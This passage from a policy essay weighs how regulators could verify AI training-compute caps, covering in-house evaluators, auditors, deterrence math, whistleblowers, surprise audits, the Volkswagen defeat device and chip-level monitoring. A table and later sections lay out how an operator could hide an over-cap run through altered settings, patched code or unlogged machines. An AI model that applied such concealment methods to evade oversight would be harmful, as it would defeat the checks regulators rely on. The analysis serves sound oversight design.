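But an evaluator on the premises can see more than a regulator who receives a monthly file. They can talk to engineers, notice which teams are busy, and ask to see a training job start. A secret run on 25,000 accelerators for 116 days would need people to repair machines, prepare data and study the results. The evaluator is more likely to hear about it if they can choose whom to interview and which rooms to enter, and if staff can speak to them privately. A secret site with a separate staff would be much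 harder to discover.

An evaluator whom the company pays and can dismiss has a reason to avoid conflict, much like a provider with one large customer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions more generally whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A law could address part of this objection by letting the government appoint the evaluators and pay them from a common fund.

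### Outside auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before there is a standard to apply.

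An auditor usually interviews staff and samples records to test whether a company follows its own procedures. This doesn't require root access. At the invented site, an auditor could pick 50 changes to the scheduler and check that two people had approved each one. This might expose carelessness or a rogue employee, but it would miss a change that management kept out of the records, because the auditor would choose the sample from a list the company supplied.

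Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by gathering evidence independent of the client's books. They count goods in warehouses and ask banks to confirm balances. An auditor of computing could count servers in the building, ask Nvidia how many accelerators it had shipped, and ask the electricity supplier for meter readings. Contracts and standards will determine whether auditors make these checks, and a company that writes the contract may prefer a narrower audit.

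### Comparing the arrangements

The table covers three ways to defeat a computing cap: changing a setting, patching the code that enforces it, and running work on machines that never appear in the logs. "Possible" means the arrangement itself does nothing to stop the method.

| Arrangement | Root on the physical machines | Changed settings | Patched code | Unlogged machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
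| The company runs its own site | The company | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| A neutral provider rents out virtual machines | The provider | Prevented | Prevented, unless the tenant finds a flaw | Prevented at that site, possible elsewhere |
| A neutral provider rents out whole machines | The tenant, while the provider keeps the network | Prevented for network limits only | Prevented for network limits only | The provider can count what it rents out, but other sites remain possible |
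| The provider has a stake in its tenant | The provider | Possible if the two collude | Possible if the two collude | Possible if the two collude |
| A data center checks customers under the US remote access rule | Usually the data center | The tenant can't, but the data center can | The tenant can't, but the data center can | Possible if the data center omits them |
| A neutral party has sole root in the company's building | The neutral party | Prevented | Prevented, unless the company finds a flaw or tampers with the hardware | Possible if the company moves chips or has another site |
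| A neutral party controls only the switches | The company | Prevented on the switches only | Prevented on the switches only | Possible |
| Evaluators work inside the company | The company | Possible, though staff may tell the evaluator | Possible, and harder to notice | Possible, though a large project may attract attention |
| Outside auditors sample the records | The company | Possible if the company hides the change | Possible | Possible, unless the auditor checks sales, power and the building |

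## What operator-run controls achieve without a guarantee

A company that runs its own data center can exceed a computing cap and keep the evidence out of its records. Many companies could likewise underpay their taxes and hide the evidence. Tax authorities still rely mainly on what companies report, because audits, informants and the threat of prison deter most large firms from cheating. Governments supervise banks and drug trials in much the same way. A regulator who insists on a guarantee before accepting a computing cap is asking for more certainty than almost any other law provides.

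Operator-run controls also prevent breaches that nobody intended. A team that adds data halfway through a training run may forget to recalculate the total. A scheduler that adds up the whole project's use and pauses the project at 90% of the cap would catch the mistake, and an honest company has no reason to disable the scheduler. It also stops employees and tenants from taking more than their share. If most breaches would be accidents or the work of one person, these controls would prevent most of them, although probably not the largest.

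A duty to keep records also forces a dishonest company to lie. Without that duty, management could exceed the cap and later say it had lost count. To hide the excess in required records, somebody has to write that the accelerators were answering customers' queries when they were training a model. In the United States, a knowingly false statement to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison, and falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to twenty. An employee convicted of either would serve the sentence personally, whereas shareholders can pay a company's fine. If outside witnesses hold fingerprints of the log, the company can't revise the false entry without detection, and an invoice or an old email may contradict it years later.

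Regulators could require all this soon, because the schedulers and logs are already running.

### When cheating does not pay

A company that cares only about money will keep to a cap if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Let p be the chance that cheating leads to a penalty, F the size of the penalty and G the gain. Cheating does not pay when:

p × F > G

Suppose the company at the invented site expects to earn an extra $500 million from a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the cap, and that the penalty is $4 billion. If the chance of detection is above 12.5%, the company would lose money on average by cheating.

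Strictly, p is the amount by which cheating raises a company's chance of being penalized. If the regulator wrongly penalizes 2% of honest companies, a cheat's chance of a penalty would have to exceed 14.5%. Perfectly forged reports add nothing to p, so the whole 12.5% would then have to come from employees, inspectors or other evidence that the company did not write.

Existing penalties are much smaller than the one in the example. California's AI safety law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. That may be enough for a law about publishing safety plans, but it would not deter an operator who could gain $500 million by breaking a cap, even if the state caught every offender.

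A fine is less likely to deter a company if the forbidden model would put it ahead of all its rivals. Suppose that lead is worth $20 billion. A $4 billion fine would then be too small even if detection were certain, and at a 12.5% chance of detection the fine would have to exceed $160 billion. Few companies could pay that, and raising a fine beyond what a company can pay adds no deterrence. The regulator could also take away the gain by ordering the company to delete the model. If a company that was caught always lost the whole gain (G) as well as the fine (F), deterrence would require p × (F + G) > G, where p is the chance of detection. With a $4 billion fine, p would have to exceed 83%. But deletion might not remove the whole gain, because the company might already have used the model to design its successor.

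When a state breaks a treaty, no court can collect F. The other parties might impose sanctions or resume their own training, but either response would also hurt them, so the violator may doubt that they will follow through. Timing also matters more, because if the gain is a military lead, only detection before the lead exists counts toward p. At the invented site, the second 10^26 operations take 29 days. A state that suspects its rival of cheating has a further motive to cheat, because it may think that compliance would leave it behind.

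### How many people have to keep the secret

Large training runs involve many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers publicly credited with work on three models or model families. The table adds the chance that at least one of them would report a violation to the regulator, assuming that all knew about it and that each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of reporting it.

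| Model | Core contributors | Chance of a report | All contributors | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (without Microsoft staff) | 85 | 8% | 287 | 25% |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 20% | 529 | 41% |
| Gemini | 712 | 51% | 1,254 | 71% |

If *n* people each have a chance q of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n. To pass the 12.5% needed in the example, 134 people would have to know. Management would try to tell far fewer, and would choose people it trusted. But the published lists leave out many who might notice something, such as maintenance crews and suppliers' staff.

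Many people could also work on a forbidden run without realizing it. An engineer may know on day 40 that training is still running, but not that the company has told the regulator those chips are serving customers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. They also recommend anonymous channels, financial rewards, and regular in-person meetings between employees and the verifier, which would make whistleblowers harder to suppress. Under US securities law, informants already receive 10% to 30% of the penalties in large cases. At that rate, a person who reported a violation that led to a $4 billion fine would receive at least $400 million.

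Legal protection for whistleblowers is uneven. The whistleblower section of California's AI safety law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a technician who noticed a secret run would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody wants to report it, because a dozen people may struggle to give the same false account of which servers were busy in March. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow scope agreed in advance, to protect the company's secrets. They advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

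Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, and point to the long history of both methods in other fields. But Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A state can confine a secret project to a small group of vetted people and keep them under surveillance.

### Surprise audits

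On-site inspectors can question staff and look at the machines on the same day. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a broad set of such simple checks could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible if the inspectors can enter the site and the company doesn't know when they are coming.

Suppose an inspector visits the invented site on four randomly chosen days a year, and would recognize the violation on half of the visits that fall within the 29 forbidden days. The chance of catching the violation is about 15%, just enough to deter the company that stands to gain $500 million. Monthly visits on random days would raise the chance to about 39%. If the company knows the dates, it can pause the run or schedule it between visits, and the chance could fall to zero.

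The Chip Security Act may allow on-site audits that companies can predict. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic" on-site audits as one way to secure exported chips, but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. A company could then move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The bill would also give the Commerce Department up to a year to begin requiring these protections.

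### When fewer people run the machines

Automation could weaken all these methods by shrinking the group that has to keep the secret. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. If 20 people could complete the forbidden run, and each still had a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance of a report would be about 2%. The fine needed to deter a $500 million gain would rise from $4 billion to about $25 billion. Better protection and rewards for people who report could offset this, because 20 people with a 1% chance each are as likely to produce a report as 200 people with a 0.1% chance each.

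Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI does all the engineering, some people will still be involved, including managers and the staff who build and repair data centers. The managers would know the most and have the strongest reason to stay silent, while a technician who replaces a failed GPU may not know what it was computing. They also consider requiring the AIs that do the engineering to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company that controls the AI's training could remove this behavior, but then at least one more person would know the secret.

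### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented test of whether penalties and insiders are enough to prevent cheating. The official US emissions test ran a car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, speed, running time and air pressure to detect the test. When it detected one, the car used its full pollution controls. On the road the car reduced them, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that nitrogen oxide emissions reached up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including nearly 600,000 in the United States.

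In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from cars driven on ordinary roads with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US emissions limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars, found they still polluted too much, and joined the EPA in withholding approval for the 2016 models. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, about seven years after the first of the cars went on sale.

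In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion in total, including buybacks, repairs and settlements. Courts in the US and Germany sent several employees to prison.

If weaker pollution controls saved Volkswagen an assumed €300 a car, or about €3.3 billion in total, then in hindsight an 11% chance of detection should have been enough to deter the fraud. But deterrence depends on what managers expect. When shareholders sued, Volkswagen replied that the largest comparable US fine before the scandal had been about $100 million.

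Insiders were also slow to speak. A Volkswagen employee told the regulators about the software in August 2015, against instructions, but only after outside measurements had left the company little room for denial. US prosecutors said that about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi destroyed documents as exposure approached. The number who knew earlier is uncertain. If 40 had known for six years, and each had a 1% chance of telling a regulator in any year, the chance of at least one report would have been about 91%, compared with about 21% if each had a 0.1% chance. The long silence fits the lower figure better, though a single case can't establish a rate.

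The comparison with a data center holds where the company controls both the behavior and the official evidence. The laboratory readings were accurate because the cars were clean while on the rollers. Similarly, the company at the invented site could show an inspector a few servers running the genuine scheduler. Repeating either test would only produce more good results. In both cases, the regulator needs a measurement that the company doesn't expect or can't influence. The Volkswagen case also shows why a regulator needs leverage. The road tests revealed suspicious results in 2014, but the company admitted the cause only when it risked being unable to sell its new cars.

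A data center is harder to check in other ways:

- Anyone could rent a Volkswagen and drive it away, but an outsider needs permission to enter a data center.
- The law limited the pollution that the researchers measured. A computing cap limits operations, which a verifier has to infer from power use or other signals.
- The illegal software remained in millions of cars for investigators to examine. A secret training run ends, and the company can delete its logs and hide the model.
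- American prosecutors had power over a company that wanted to sell cars in the United States. They would have much less over a foreign government that ran its own data center.

### The dispute over hardware controls

For AI chips, the nearest equivalent to the road test would be a device, built into the chip or attached to it, that the operator can't control. In its August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia opposes any built-in control that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia argues that such a control would undermine trust in American technology and create a single point of failure, which hackers or hostile governments could use to shut down hospital scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI systems. It prefers optional software that customers control.

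Foreign customers also worry about remote shutdown. Nvidia's post responded to China's internet regulator, which had accused the company of building kill switches and extensive tracking into its chips, according to Heise's *Nvidia's response to China*. Nvidia denied the accusation. A state that depends on imported chips might reject a treaty that let a rival shut them down. Baker and colleagues also take this risk seriously and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

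Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from 1993 that let the authorities recover users' keys. The example supports Nvidia's claim that built-in controls can have serious flaws. But the best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, helped the owner of the device. The chip accepted a message only if it included a valid access field for the authorities, and that field was protected by a checksum with 65,536 possible values. A user could try random fields until one passed, then encrypt messages that the authorities could not read. Clipper is therefore also a warning to regulators that people who have the hardware may be able to bypass its controls.

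The objection to kill switches is much weaker against devices that only measure. A sensor clamped around a power cable can't switch off a radar system, and if its design were published, it wouldn't be a secret backdoor. The customer could know about it and consent to it before buying the chip. The main conflict is over who controls the device after the sale. Nvidia wants the user to control it, but under a computing cap the user is the party the regulator has to check.

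Those who want stronger evidence point out that self-monitoring has failed to prevent chip smuggling. Fortune reported that in May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips and that customers "monitor themselves very carefully". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, while maintaining that Nvidia had complied with export controls. His admission shows that a supplier can vouch for its customers, sincerely or not, and be wrong, though it doesn't show that customers would also lie about a training cap.

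The two sides also disagree about whether the technology exists. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of what tracking would need, and independent experts agreed. The chip industry's association doubts it. The bill's drafters have avoided taking a side. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that location signals, inspections or companies' own statements could each satisfy the bill. Accepting companies' statements would leave the regulator relying again on evidence that the operator writes. Nvidia has declined to say whether its Fleet Intelligence software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

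Estimates of the time needed also differ widely. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG, the secure device that attaches to a chip, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The earlier estimate of five and a half to eight years includes the time to get new mechanisms into enough data centers. Cost depends on how precise the evidence has to be. Baker and colleagues say that narrow error margins might require a sensor or network tap for every accelerator, or millions of devices in total. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

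Experiments are also needed to find out whether such devices would make data centers less secure. Some chips already have security features that protect customers against hackers, but a new device could have new flaws. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programs first, then having expert teams, possibly from intelligence agencies, attack the devices, and starting mass production only after that. Little of this work had begun when they wrote, and grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 totaled $4.1 million.
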